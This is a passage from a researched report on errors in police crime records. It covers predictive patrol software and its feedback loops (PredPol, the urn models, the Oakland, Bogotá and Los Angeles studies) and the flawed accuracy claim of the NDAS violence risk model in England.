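The simplest correction is to divide each recorded count by the estimated share of crimes that reach the records. This works if the analyst knows the share for each place. Dividing area A's 490 recorded crimes by 0.49 and area B's 302 by 0.302 gives 1,000 for both. But if the analyst knows only the national share of 40%, the results are 1,225 and 755, and A still appears to have 62% more crime.

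The Crime Survey has too few interviews to give reliable local estimates of the share of crimes known to the police. If respondents in one force area described 100 crimes and the police knew about 40 of them, the true share could easily be anywhere from 30% to 50%. For every 4,000 crimes known to the police, the corrected total could then be from 8,000 to 13,300.

Small-area estimation reduces this uncertainty by combining survey answers with information about each area, such as census data. But it partly assumes that similar populations behave alike, so two estates with the same census profile may get similar estimates even if residents of one stopped calling the police after a badly handled raid.

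Crime surveys also usually count crimes where the victims live, while police count them where they happen. If a commuter is robbed in the city centre, the survey counts the robbery in their home suburb and the police count it in the centre. *Estimating Crime in Place*, by Cernat, Buil-Gil and colleagues, examined 73 Barcelona neighbourhoods using a survey that asked victims where each crime took place. Mapping crimes by where they took place produced a pattern very similar to that in police records, but mapping them by victims' homes did not. Calibration is therefore more reliable when the survey asks where crimes took place, especially in city centres.

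### Testing how much error a finding can survive

Researchers who do not know what share of crimes is recorded in each place can still test whether plausible errors would change their conclusions. *Exploring the impact of measurement error in police recorded crime rates* (Pina-Sánchez, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduced rcme, a free package for running this test in the statistical language R. Researchers first run their regression on the police figures. They then choose a range for the share of crimes recorded and a range for how strongly that share depends on the variable under study. The software adjusts the crime rates for each combination of values and runs the regression again.

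The paper tests the method on criminal damage in 982 London neighbourhoods, to see whether there is less damage where residents trust each other and intervene to prevent trouble, which criminologists call collective efficacy. In the police figures, each one-standard-deviation increase in collective efficacy was associated with 0.26 fewer offences per 1,000 residents, compared with an average of 2.71. The researchers tried assuming that 25%, 35% and 45% of offences were recorded, and let that share rise or fall by up to 10% with each such increase.

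The beneficial effect remained in most cases and was usually larger than the estimate from police figures. If police recorded 25% of offences everywhere, the true effect would be about four times that estimate. However, the true average crime rate would also be four times the recorded rate, so each step would still be associated with about 10% less criminal damage.

The link between collective efficacy and recording matters more. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the true percentage reduction is nearly twice as large if the share of crime recorded rises by 10% with each step, but disappears if the share falls by 10%. The researchers consider a rise more likely because their measure of collective efficacy includes willingness to call the police. They also cite their finding in *Using Synthetic Crime Data to Understand Patterns of Police Undercounting* (Brunton-Smith, Buil-Gil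 and colleagues, 2024) that police recorded a larger share of crime in areas with more collective efficacy.

The software's results depend on the ranges that the researcher chooses, and there is often little evidence for the second range. The software also leaves out random error and assumes that police never record too many crimes. It produces a range of answers to a research question, so a force cannot use it to find out which of two neighbourhoods really has more crime.

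### Combining imperfect sources

Latent-variable models use several imperfect measures to estimate something that nobody can observe directly, such as the true crime rate. *Estimating the Reliability of Crime Data in Geographic Areas* (Brunton-Smith, Cernat and colleagues, 2024) used three such measures: police records, the crimes that survey respondents described, and the subset of those crimes that respondents said had been reported to the police. It compared them for violence, burglary, vehicle crime and criminal damage from 2011 to 2019.

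Their model divides the differences between areas into three parts. It treats differences that appear in all the sources as real differences in crime, differences that appear in one source across all four offences as a feature of that source, and the rest as random error.

At police force level, only about 10% of the variation in police figures was error, and less than half of that was random. Random error alone made up 24% of the variation in the survey's estimates of crimes experienced and 35% in its estimates of crimes reported. Although police figures miss most crime, they are therefore better than the survey for comparing force areas. This also suggests that uneven recording causes less of the disagreement between police and survey figures than researchers had assumed. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues had attributed half of the spread to the police in their regression simulations.

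Comparisons were less reliable between smaller areas and for some offences. Across all three sources, real differences accounted for 76% of the variation between forces but only 62% between community safety partnerships. Between forces, the share was 87% for vehicle crime and 83% for burglary, but 71% for violence and 63% for criminal damage. The study did not cover neighbourhoods or streets, where accuracy matters most for patrol maps.

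The model also cannot detect an error that all its sources share. If people in one area tell neither the police nor an interviewer about violence at home, the model will make the area look safer than it is.

### Larger areas and better-reported offences

Analysts can avoid some of the error by comparing larger areas. In the Manchester simulation, moving from output areas to wards cut the standard deviation from 3.3 points to 0.6. But a patrol cannot use figures for a ward of 16,000 people to decide which street to visit. Using larger areas also does not remove an error that affects a whole force. If a force records too few crimes everywhere, its total is as far off as its street figures. Comparing places within one force avoids this problem if all its stations apply the rules in the same way.

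Comparisons between places are also more reliable for well-reported offences. If two areas have the same number of car thefts, but the police learn of 95% in one and 85% in the other, the first appears to have 12% more. If the rates were 45% and 35%, also ten points apart, it would appear to have 29% more. ONS names residential burglary as an offence that is both well reported and well recorded.

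Even when police record most crimes on average, comparisons between places can be misleading if the share recorded varies widely. Police records contained about 89% of American homicides, but a comparison with death records suggested that this share had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between states. Some of that variation comes from errors in the death records, but Pina-Sánchez and colleagues found that even half of it could bias a regression.

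Choosing a better-reported offence also changes what is being compared, since a reliable map of car theft is a poor guide to where people are being assaulted. Ambulance records provide a check on violence data that does not depend on the police, although they miss victims who never call for medical help.

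## Place-based prediction and feedback from police activity

Place-based prediction software turns a force's crime records into a daily list of places to patrol. The officers who go there may discover and record more crimes, and the software then uses those records in its next forecast. This feedback loop can badly distort forecasts of crimes that the police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession. It matters much less for burglary, which victims report, although victims' reports also introduce errors.

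### How past records become tomorrow's hotspots

The American company PredPol based its software on the self-exciting point process, a model from the study of earthquakes and aftershocks. The model assumes that some places always have more crime than others and that each crime temporarily raises the risk of more crime nearby. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) explain in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* that burglars, for instance, return to the same area and gang conflicts lead to retaliation. Researchers have tried the method in the field with police in Los Angeles and Kent.

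The software divides a city into small boxes and calculates an expected crime rate for each. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give PredPol's formula for the rate in box r at time t:

> λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μᵣ, is the background rate, which stays the same from day to day. The second term sums the after-effects of every earlier recorded crime in that box, where tᵢ is the time of each crime. Each after-effect starts at θω and fades at rate ω. It totals θ over all future time, so if θ is 0.3, ten crimes directly trigger three more on average.

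To estimate these values, the software starts with a guess and calculates how likely each past crime is to be an after-effect of an earlier one. It uses those probabilities to improve the guess and repeats the process until the values settle. Some versions let the after-effect spread to neighbouring streets. Others use several types of crime and weight each separately, according to *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017).

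For example, two boxes might both have θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1 per day. Box A has a background rate of 0.05 burglaries a day and Box B has 0.04, but Box B has just had a burglary.

| Days since the burglary | Forecast for Box A | Forecast for Box B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| 15 | 0.050 | 0.047 |

Box B ranks above Box A for eleven days, and then the order reverses. A force with enough officers for only one box would patrol B first and then switch to A.

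In a 2014 test that the same review describes, a model with both terms predicted crime better than a model with only one. The added complexity may not help much, though. In a Pittsburgh field experiment that Akpinar and colleagues cite, a simple moving average of past counts captured more crime on average than self-exciting models, which depend on the same records.

### What a wrong entry does to the forecast

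PredPol said it used only the type, place and time of each crime. An error in any of these fields would change the forecast for Box B.

| Error in the record of the burglary | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| Officer records it as criminal damage | Box B never overtakes Box A in a burglary forecast |
| Officer enters an address in another box | The other box gets the eleven-day increase |
| Force enters it a week late, with the correct date | Box B ranks first for four days |
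| Force enters it a week late, with the date of entry | Box B ranks first for eleven days, starting a week late |
| Force enters it twice | Box B ranks first for eighteen days |

Even a small address error can cause this. The boxes in PredPol's Los Angeles trial were 500 feet (about 150 metres) on each side, so an error of one street could be enough.

The effects of a single error fade within weeks, but repeated errors alter the background rate, which does not fade. If officers in one neighbourhood regularly record burglaries as criminal damage, the software will treat that neighbourhood as permanently safer. Repeated errors in dates can distort the forecast for the whole city. When staff clear a backlog and record the day of entry as the date of every burglary, the software finds a false cluster and overestimates how strongly one burglary leads to another.

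### Crimes that officers discover

Ensign and colleagues distinguish reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, from discovered incidents, which officers observe on patrol. A burglary victim can call the police from anywhere in the city, but cannabis possession will probably be recorded only if an officer stops the person carrying it. The number of recorded possession offences in a neighbourhood therefore depends on how many officers are there and what they do.

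Police learn of most recorded crimes from victims or witnesses. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in which victims or witnesses reported about 80% of the crimes known to police, and officers at the scene reported about 6%. The comparison with earthquakes fails for that 6%, because officers detect drug possession only where they go, whereas seismographs, as *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) points out, are everywhere and detect an earthquake wherever it happens.

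Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested what PredPol's algorithm would do with drug records from Oakland, California. They estimated where people used drugs by applying the results of a national health survey to an artificial population that matched the city's residents. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. But neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and not white, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

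They then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it chose each part of the city. It would have sent police to black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at roughly the same rate. The algorithm reproduced the pattern in the records without any feedback.

In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed these extra crimes into later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between targeted areas and others widened over the year. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation cannot show how fast the gap would grow in practice. The assumption also limits the feedback, because the extra crimes in an area can never exceed a fifth of those originally recorded there.

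Lum answered critics of the study in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a research organisation. One objection was that people do not always use drugs at home, where the survey-based estimates placed them. Lum replied that about 65% of the records concerned possession and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social events. People may travel across town to a party, so the estimates could be wrong for particular streets, but such errors can hardly explain a 200-fold difference in arrests.

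Another objection was that PredPol did not predict drug crime. Lum and Isaac had chosen drugs because health surveys offer a comparison that does not depend on the police, and Lum argued that any unevenly collected records would cause the same problem. That argument is right in principle, but the size of the distortion in Oakland is weak evidence about burglary, which enters police records in a different way. The study also used none of the predictions that PredPol gave to police. The Markup (2021) noted that few independent reviews of such software had been done because the companies had not released their raw data.

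### Where the loop leads

To find out where feedback would eventually lead, Ensign and colleagues represented a force's records as an urn of coloured balls. One officer patrols two areas, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each crime on record in B. Every day has three steps:

1. The officer draws a ball at random and patrols the area that matches its colour.
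2. The officer discovers a crime there with a certain probability, which is the area's true crime rate.
3. The officer puts the ball back and, after discovering a crime, adds another of the same colour.

If the two areas have the same crime rate, the officer should divide the days equally, but the split settles at a value that depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely, while with many balls the split stays close to where it began. Oakland's two areas with the most drug incidents had 609 and 379 on record. Starting from those numbers, the officer would keep spending about 62% of days in the first area, even if crime were no more common there. New discoveries do not correct the imbalance because the officer finds crimes in proportion to the visits.

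If the rates differ even slightly, the officer eventually patrols only one area. Ensign and colleagues give the example of a 10% chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. If the officer starts by visiting both equally often, B supplies 52.4% of the new balls (11 ÷ 21), which is the correct share. But the officer then visits B more often, which raises its share of new balls above 52.4% and leads to still more visits.

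When crime rates are this close, B's share grows very slowly. By a rough calculation from the model, an urn that began with 100 balls of each colour would need about 14,000 discovered crimes before B's share reached 60%, and trillions before it reached 90%. The share grows faster if the crime rates differ more or if the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions, using estimates of daily drug incidents for the two Oakland areas and giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 days, the simulation moved towards sending every patrol to the busier area, which should have received 56.7% of them.

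Crimes reported by residents limit the feedback, because they arrive from both areas regardless of where the officer is. For this case, the long-run share of patrols in A is

> x = (1 + κ)/2 − √(((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ)

where λ is A's correct share and κ is the weight of reported crime in both areas divided by the weighted difference in discovered crime. With equal weight on reported and discovered crimes in the 10% and 11% example, κ is 10.5 ÷ 0.5 = 21 and λ is 10 ÷ 21. The formula then gives 11 − √(121 − 10) ≈ 0.464 for A, which leaves 53.6% for B.

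| Weight on reported crimes | B's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 71.0% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 90% | 52.5% |
| 100% | 52.4% (correct) |

In this example, nearly all of the error disappears well before reported crimes make up all of the data. Ensign and colleagues are more pessimistic because, in their simulations, PredPol's algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes. The table also assumes that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate.

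### Correcting for where the police went

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction in which the software uses a smaller share of the crimes police discovered in areas where it was more likely to send them. If an officer makes 90 visits to A and 10 to B and discovers one crime on each visit, the records show nine times as much crime in A, although the rates are equal. The correction keeps each record from A with a probability of 10% and each record from B with a probability of 90%, which leaves about nine from each area.

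In the urn model, the officer draws a second ball after discovering a crime and adds a new one only if the two colours differ. This discards most of the data. A force could instead keep every record and divide each area's count by the probability that the area was patrolled. If area A has 90 records and a patrol probability of 0.9, and area B has 10 records and a probability of 0.1, the estimate for each is 100 (90 ÷ 0.9 and 10 ÷ 0.1). Survey statisticians use the same method when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample.

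The correction worked in simulations of the urn and, on average, with PredPol's algorithm, although PredPol's forecasts remained noisy. Because the correction changes only the software's input data, a force could apply it without access to a supplier's code.

To correct its crime data for where it patrols, a force would have to know which crimes officers discovered and how likely a patrol was in each place. The correction also assumes that an hour of patrol is equally productive everywhere. If officers search twice as many people per hour in place A as in place B, they will find more drugs in A for the same level of drug use, and the correction will not remove that error. Sending some patrols to randomly chosen places would keep the forecast from determining where all the new data came from, but the same difference in searching would distort those data too.

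### Victims' reports can also misplace hotspots

PredPol responded to such criticism by saying that it used no arrests, drug offences or traffic citations. Azavea, which made a rival product called HunchLab, said that its models concentrated on property and violent crime and used victims' reports. Leaving out crimes that police discover themselves breaks the feedback loop in the urn model, but the data still undercount crime in areas where victims seldom call the police.

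Akpinar and colleagues studied this problem by simulating crime in Bogotá, Colombia. They took victimization and reporting rates for the city's 19 urban districts from a survey of about 10,000 residents covering the first half of 2014. Depending on the district, between 5% and 18% of residents had been victims of crime, and between 13% and 33% of those victims had reported it. The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes that matched the victimization rates, then removed unreported crimes according to each district's reporting rate.

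They trained one self-exciting model on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. Each day both models chose 50 hotspots from a grid of one-kilometre squares. The first model gave each district about the right number of hotspots, while the second shifted hotspots from districts with low reporting rates to districts with high ones.

Usaquén had the highest share of victims in the city, 18%, and the lowest reporting rate, 13%. The second model gave it only about a fifth of the hotspots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, received 26% too many hotspots. A square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to be marked as a hotspot. No police activity was involved, so feedback cannot explain the result. A moving average produced similar errors.

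The researchers then divided each forecast by the district's reporting rate. The number of hotspots in each district was then closer to the truth, but the corrected forecasts often chose the wrong squares. For example, two squares in Usaquén might each have 20 crimes, with victims reporting one in the first and four in the second. Dividing by Usaquén's reporting rate of 0.13 gives about 8 and 31, which keeps the fourfold difference that arose by chance.

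Reporting rates vary more within Bogotá than between the averages for deprived and well-off areas in England. Uneven reporting would therefore probably shift hotspots less in an English city, unless rates in individual neighbourhoods differ much more than those averages do.

### The Los Angeles trial

The best field evidence on whether predictions change who gets arrested comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. Either an algorithm of the type PredPol uses or a police analyst, assigned at random each day, had chosen the boxes, and officers did not know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

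*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on the two kinds of day and found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of the people arrested, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests in each division did not rise.

Inside the boxes, however, police made about twice as many arrests on the algorithm's days. The researchers attribute this to better forecasts, which sent officers to places with more crime. Arrests per crime in the boxes support that explanation:

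| Division | Analyst's boxes | Algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 10.3% | 10.7% |

Only the fall in Foothill was statistically significant.

The Los Angeles trial compared an algorithm with human analysts, so it could not show whether both sent police to the wrong places. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it also could not show whether arrests in the city were already biased. They had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and they warn that predicting discretionary offences or arrests might give a worse result.

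The trial's design also made long-term feedback impossible to detect. Each division switched between the algorithm and the analysts, so any crimes that officers discovered on a day with one method were in the records before the next day with the other. A test of feedback would need to keep some areas on one method for months or years and compare them with areas kept on the other.

Patrols may also prevent crime, which would counteract the feedback loop. If officers deter burglars in a box, victims there report fewer burglaries and the software sends the next patrol elsewhere. In Los Angeles, patrols following the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4% on average, compared with 3.5% for patrols following the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm was better. Akpinar and colleagues cite mixed results from other cities. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found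 no significant reduction. In Pittsburgh, serious violence fell by 34% in temporary hotspots and 24% in long-standing ones, and the police made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols.

Simulations often leave this effect out. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which uses crime data from Baltimore, lists this omission among its limitations. It also applies the same reporting probability to all neighbourhoods, an assumption that the Bogotá simulation showed to be risky. According to the study, several days of high crime in different neighbourhoods could reverse a system's bias.

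### Records made by unlawful policing

Analysts can in principle estimate a reporting rate or a patrol rate, but records produced by police misconduct are harder to correct. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) examined 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive systems and where official investigations or courts had dealt with corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. By "dirty data" they mean records shaped by such conduct, including arrests based on planted evidence and deliberately altered crime statistics.

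They compared the dates of the misconduct with the dates of the predictive systems. In nine places, data from a period of unlawful policing was available to the system. They argue that nobody can rely on forecasts in such places without extensive independent auditing. They also argue that removing drug and traffic offences from the data is not enough, because officers also use discretion in deciding what to investigate and record as a crime.

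Data that were available to a predictive system may not have been used in it, however, and the evidence differs from case to case. City officials in New Orleans said in presentations that the sources for Palantir's software included police reports, calls for service and cards on which officers noted encounters with residents. The Justice Department had already found serious problems with the force's records, and Richardson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had cleaned them. The evidence is much weaker in Maricopa County, Arizona, where a federal court ruled in 2013 that the sheriff's office had unconstitutionally stopped and detained Latino drivers. Mesa, a city in the county, later bought PredPol and had access to a regional platform containing the sheriff's data, but there is no evidence that those data went into the forecasts.

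Richardson and colleagues therefore show a serious risk of distorted forecasts in nine places, but they do not show that the distortion occurred. Their case for auditing is still sound, because a police department that will not say what data it used gives the public no reason to trust the result.

Maricopa also shows how misconduct can affect data that seem independent of the police. The Justice Department found that the sheriff's practices had created a "wall of distrust" that made victims and witnesses less willing to report crimes. Unlawful stops can therefore raise the number of crimes police discover in a neighbourhood and lower the number reported to them. Forecasts based on these counts would send too many officers there for drug crime and too few for burglary.

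### Predictive mapping in Britain

Amnesty International UK made a similar case against British forces in *Automated Racism*, a report published in February 2025. It found that almost three quarters of UK police forces had used predictive systems, some to forecast where crime would happen and some to assess individuals. It argued that the systems used discriminatory data and that using them breached the UK's human rights obligations. Amnesty International's *UK*, a press release on the report, gives the number of forces as at least 33, including the Metropolitan Police, West Midlands and Essex.

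The National Police Chiefs' Council responded that the public would expect forces to concentrate resources where most crime is reported. That is a reasonable defence of sending patrols to burglary hotspots instead of spreading them evenly, but it does not address the problem in the Bogotá simulation, where the areas with the most reports were not always those with the most crime.

The criticism about discriminatory data applies more to some tools than others. A map based on drug offences or stop and search records will largely repeat past decisions about where to send officers, while a map of car thefts will do so much less because victims report most of them. A count of the forces that use prediction does not distinguish between these kinds of tool, so each force should publish which types of offence its software uses and what share of them officers discovered themselves.

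This information will matter even more for a national system. In August 2025 the UK government announced plans for an interactive map forecasting where crime is likely to happen in England and Wales. The map is meant to combine data from the police, councils and social services, and the full version is due by 2030.

Forces record different shares of reported crime, so the map should rank places only within each force. Its developers would also need to store the date and place of every patrol it prompts. Without these records, nobody could apply the correction for discovered crimes or measure whether the patrols worked.

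### Do officers allow for missing reports?

Police forces often present forecasts as advice, which leaves room for experienced officers to recognise that residents of an area under-report crime. González, De Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data*, tested whether officers do this. Their participants were Colombian police captains, who usually decide where to send patrols. The captains saw the number of crime reports from each of two invented neighbourhoods and the share of crimes that residents reported in each. They had to say which neighbourhood had more crime, and could earn money for being right.

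For example, a neighbourhood with 100 reports and a reporting rate of 50% has 200 crimes, more than the 160 in a neighbourhood with 120 reports and a rate of 75%. The captains were right 77% of the time when the reporting rates did not affect the answer, but only 41% of the time, worse than guessing, when they did. When the captains could choose whether to see the reporting rates, 36% did not look at them at all.

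Some captains received advice from an algorithm that correctly adjusted for reporting. Captains who already made this adjustment tended to follow the advice, and those who did not tended to override it. An earlier version of the study, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025), reports that the advice did not improve predictions on average. In another part of the experiment, choosing a neighbourhood raised its reporting rate in the next round, and neighbourhoods in one city started with higher rates. In those conditions, 37% of the 182 captains became stuck in a cycle of overestimating crime in the places they had already chosen.

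These were abstract puzzles, and captains may do better in districts they know. But the result undermines the assumption that a human decision-maker will correct a biased map. It also shows that a commander who sends patrols based on last month's figures can create the same feedback loop without software.

Forces could also look for areas whose crime records seem unusual. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes software that groups areas with similar patterns of recorded crime and highlights any whose reporting profile differs from the rest of its group. According to the paper, such a difference does not measure missing crime. A force can use it only to decide where to investigate, and if every area in a group under-reports in the same way, the software will not highlight any of them.

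### Calls for service as an alternative

Calls for service are requests from the public for police help, such as 999 and 101 calls. They reach the police before anyone decides whether to record a crime, so forecasts based on them avoid many of the errors introduced later. If a commander has a burglary reclassified as criminal damage, the victim's call remains on record. Each call also has an automatic timestamp, which would help a force that takes more than a week to record most of its crimes.

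HunchLab's makers used the public's calls to the police as data on what they termed quality-of-life crimes, arguing that these calls do not suffer from enforcement bias. Richardson and colleagues object that calls can reflect callers' prejudices. If residents phone the police about teenagers because of their race, a forecast based on those calls will send officers to the same teenagers. The size of this effect is unknown. A 2018 review by the US National Academies, which Richardson and colleagues cite, treated racial bias in calls as an open question.

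Using calls instead of crime records removes errors in the recording rate from the counting identity but doesn't change the reporting rate. In the earlier example of Areas A and B, the switch would cut the false gap only from 62% to 43%. It would make no difference in the Bogotá simulation, which assumed that the police recorded every reported crime.

Calls also have faults that crime records do not. Ten people may phone about one fight, and a phone in somebody's pocket may dial 999 by accident. The caller's location may not be the scene of the crime. The opening code is only a call handler's first impression. An analyst would need to merge repeat calls, exclude entries that officers created themselves and check a sample of the codes. Forces log calls in different ways, so calls are a poor basis for a national map.

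For burglary and car theft, crime records are usually the better input, since victims report most of these crimes and an officer has at least checked the details. Calls are more useful for violence and antisocial behaviour, where English forces have failed to record many crimes. A force that maps both can find areas where people often call about violence but officers record little of it. Supervisors should listen to some of those calls before they accept a forecast that such an area is safe.

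## Risk scores for people built on crime records

In a person-based risk score, a wrong entry in a crime record can put somebody on a list of likely offenders, while in a predictive map it can send a patrol to the wrong street for a few weeks. Scoring people also adds a source of error that mapping avoids, because software has to match each record to a person.

### How a score is built

Developers usually take four steps:

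1. They link records, so that every crime report, custody record and intelligence log about one person forms a single history.
2. They choose an outcome label, the event that will count as offending. It may be an arrest, a charge, a conviction or being named as a suspect.
3. They train a model on older histories to find what distinguished the people who later had that outcome.
4. They set a threshold above which a person counts as high risk.

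The best-documented English example is the Most Serious Violence model of the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS), a project that the Home Office funded and West Midlands Police led for several forces. According to the NDAS *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019), the model was meant to predict which people already known to the police would commit their first serious violent offence with a gun or knife within the next 24 months. The label was a charge for such an offence.

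The model used crime reports, intelligence reports, custody records and data on organised crime groups. The team used these to calculate how often each person had offended, been a victim or appeared in an intelligence report. It also measured how closely the written accounts resembled descriptions of guns and knives, and how closely each person was linked to people charged with serious violence. It left out ethnicity, gender and location. The team trained the model on data from before 2014 and tested it on data from 2015 and 2016.

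The threshold depended partly on staffing. Superintendent Nick Dale, who presented the project to the advisory West Midlands Police Ethics Committee (2019), said a force might struggle to work with more than 100 to 150 people.

### Whose record is it?

Records in different systems often lack a common identity number, so software compares names, dates of birth and other details. Suppose two databases each cover the same 300,000 people. Before any comparison, the odds that an entry in one belongs to the same person as a given entry in the other are about 1 to 300,000. A matching date of birth multiplies the odds by about 20,000, because roughly one in 20,000 unrelated adults would share it. If one person in 1,000 has the surname, a match on that multiplies the odds by another 1,000:

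> 20,000 × 1,000 ÷ 300,000 ≈ 67 to 1 in favour of a match

If one person in 100 has the surname, roughly one such link in eight is wrong. Checking first names and addresses reduces these errors, but people with common names are still more likely to be linked to somebody else's record. A false link can put one man's assaults on another man's record, while a missed link makes a repeat offender look like two people with short histories.

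In NDAS, officers and staff created the links when they entered crime and intelligence logs. Dale told the committee that a wrong link would have very little effect on the model's accuracy. That may be true on average across millions of people, but links to somebody charged with a stabbing were among the model's predictors, so a wrong one could still distort an individual's score.

### How recording errors enter the score

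Even when every record belongs to the right person, the history may be wrong.

| What happens in the records | Effect on the person's history |
|---|---|
| An officer leaves off a knife flag | A stabbing may not count as knife crime |
| A victim reports stalking and a minor assault together | Since June 2023, only the stalking normally has an offence code |
| A force cancels a crime, but an intelligence log repeats the allegation | The suspect still has an extra intelligence entry |
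| A force never records an assault | The attacker's next assault looks like a first offence |
| A prisoner falsely admits to unsolved burglaries | The prisoner's history is too long and the real burglar's too short |

Cancelled crimes are the hardest of these to spot. Even if the force cancelled a crime because it never happened, a model that counts how often someone appears in intelligence logs will still raise the suspect's score unless somebody also corrects the log.

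In its briefing note, NDAS said the team had found "no significant data quality issues or gaps". The team had removed variables with many blanks or almost no variation, and planned automatic checks for wrong formats and old dates. None of these checks can detect unrecorded crimes. HMICFRS's *West Midlands Police* reported in the late 2010s that the force was recording only 77.9% of the violent crime reported to it. HMICFRS's *Overall summary* shows that the rate had risen to 93.2% by a later inspection. A model trained on the earlier data would therefore have learned from histories that were missing more violent crime.

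### Labels that measure police action

A charge requires somebody to offend, the police to learn of the offence and record it, and investigators to find enough evidence against a suspect. For offences that victims report, this extends the counting identity:

> share of offences that lead to a charge = reporting rate × recording rate × charge rate

Nationally, 42% of crimes are reported to police, who record 94.8% of those. Assuming that one recorded crime in ten leads to a charge, about 4% of all crimes do. A model trained on charges treats the people responsible for the other 96% as non-offenders, unless police charge them with something else.

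This matters more because police do not detect everybody's offences equally well. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people offend at the same rate, but police charge half of the offenders in Group A and a quarter of those in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who offend | 200 | 200 |
| People police charge | 100 | 50 |
| People the model flags | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged people whom police charge | 40 | 20 |
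| Precision, measured against charges | 20% | 20% |
| Recall, measured against charges | 40% | 40% |
| Flagged people who really offend | 80 | 80 |
| Flagged people who do not offend | 120 | 20 |

Precision (here the share of flagged people whom police later charge) and recall (the share of charged people whom the model had flagged) are identical for the two groups, so a developer who checked only these would conclude that the model treats them alike. In fact it wrongly flags six times as many non-offenders in Group A. (The last two rows assume that police charge flagged and unflagged offenders in the same group at the same rate.)

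A more careful developer might compare false positive rates, the share of people without a charge whom the model flagged. These are 18% for Group A (160 out of 900) and 8% for Group B (80 out of 950). But the developer might attribute the difference to a higher rate of offending in Group A, when the data show only a higher rate of being charged. If police also watch flagged people more closely, the resulting extra charges will seem to confirm the predictions, as in the feedback loops of patrol software.

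Choosing another label changes the balance of errors. Counting everyone named as a suspect would include more offenders, but also people who were merely accused. Convictions are stronger evidence of guilt but leave out more offenders.

### The violence model's failed accuracy claim

In November 2019 the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS) told the ethics committee that its model had a precision of 54% in the West Midlands and 74% in West Yorkshire. Precision here is the share of people flagged by the model who had gone on to commit their first serious violent offence with a gun or knife. NDAS's slides for the same meeting, *NDAS An overview* (2019), gave a single figure of 73%.

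A precision of 54% was remarkably high for offences this rare, but almost all the committee members thought it seemed very low. Dale said that about 1,300 of the 2.4 million people in the data, or 0.05%, had committed one, so the model was right about 1,000 times as often as a random choice would have been. A result that good should have prompted somebody to check the data for a mistake. The committee did ask for more work on the model's errors, and declined to advise on approval until it had more information.

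The team itself found a coding error "in the definition of the training dataset" while reworking the predictors to fit a new way of organising the data, as part of preparing the model for live use, according to the National Data Analytics Solution's *Proposed Approach to develop an Ethical Framework* (2020). In that March update, the team told the committee that with the available data it could not identify people before their first gun or knife offence "with any degree of precision".

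In July the National Data Analytics Solution (2020) withdrew both accuracy figures and said the real precision was "significantly lower", without giving a number. Futurism, summarising a WIRED magazine investigation, put precision below 20%.

Neither update explains which people or events the code had wrongly included or left out. An error confined to the training data would normally make a model do worse on later data, so the same mistake probably affected the test data too. For example, if the code had wrongly included people with a history of serious violence, the model could have scored well by identifying repeat offenders, who are easier to predict. The fault was in the project's code, so perfect crime recording would not have prevented it.

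The project's delivery partner had earlier asked somebody outside NDAS to review the method and results, but the reviewer missed the error. The reviewer recommended trying other algorithms, a different balance of offenders and non-offenders in the training data, and a better selection of variables, all of which left the definition of the dataset unchanged.

### The attempt to rescue it

NDAS then tried dropping three conditions: that the offence was the person's first, that it involved a weapon, and that the weapon was a gun or knife. Precision was highest when it dropped all three. But the new model would mostly identify people with long police histories, many of whom had already had help or attention from the police.

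The team therefore proposed using the model to narrow down lists that forces already had. It tested this by recreating the list for Project Guardian, a West Midlands programme against knife crime, from one historical snapshot. The last row of the table is derived from the other two.

| People on the recreated list | Number | Serious violence within two years | Serious violence with a knife |
|---|---|---|---|
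| Everybody | 65 | 24 (37%) | 8 (12%) |
| Rated "elevated risk" by the model | 29 | 13 (45%) | 6 (21%) |
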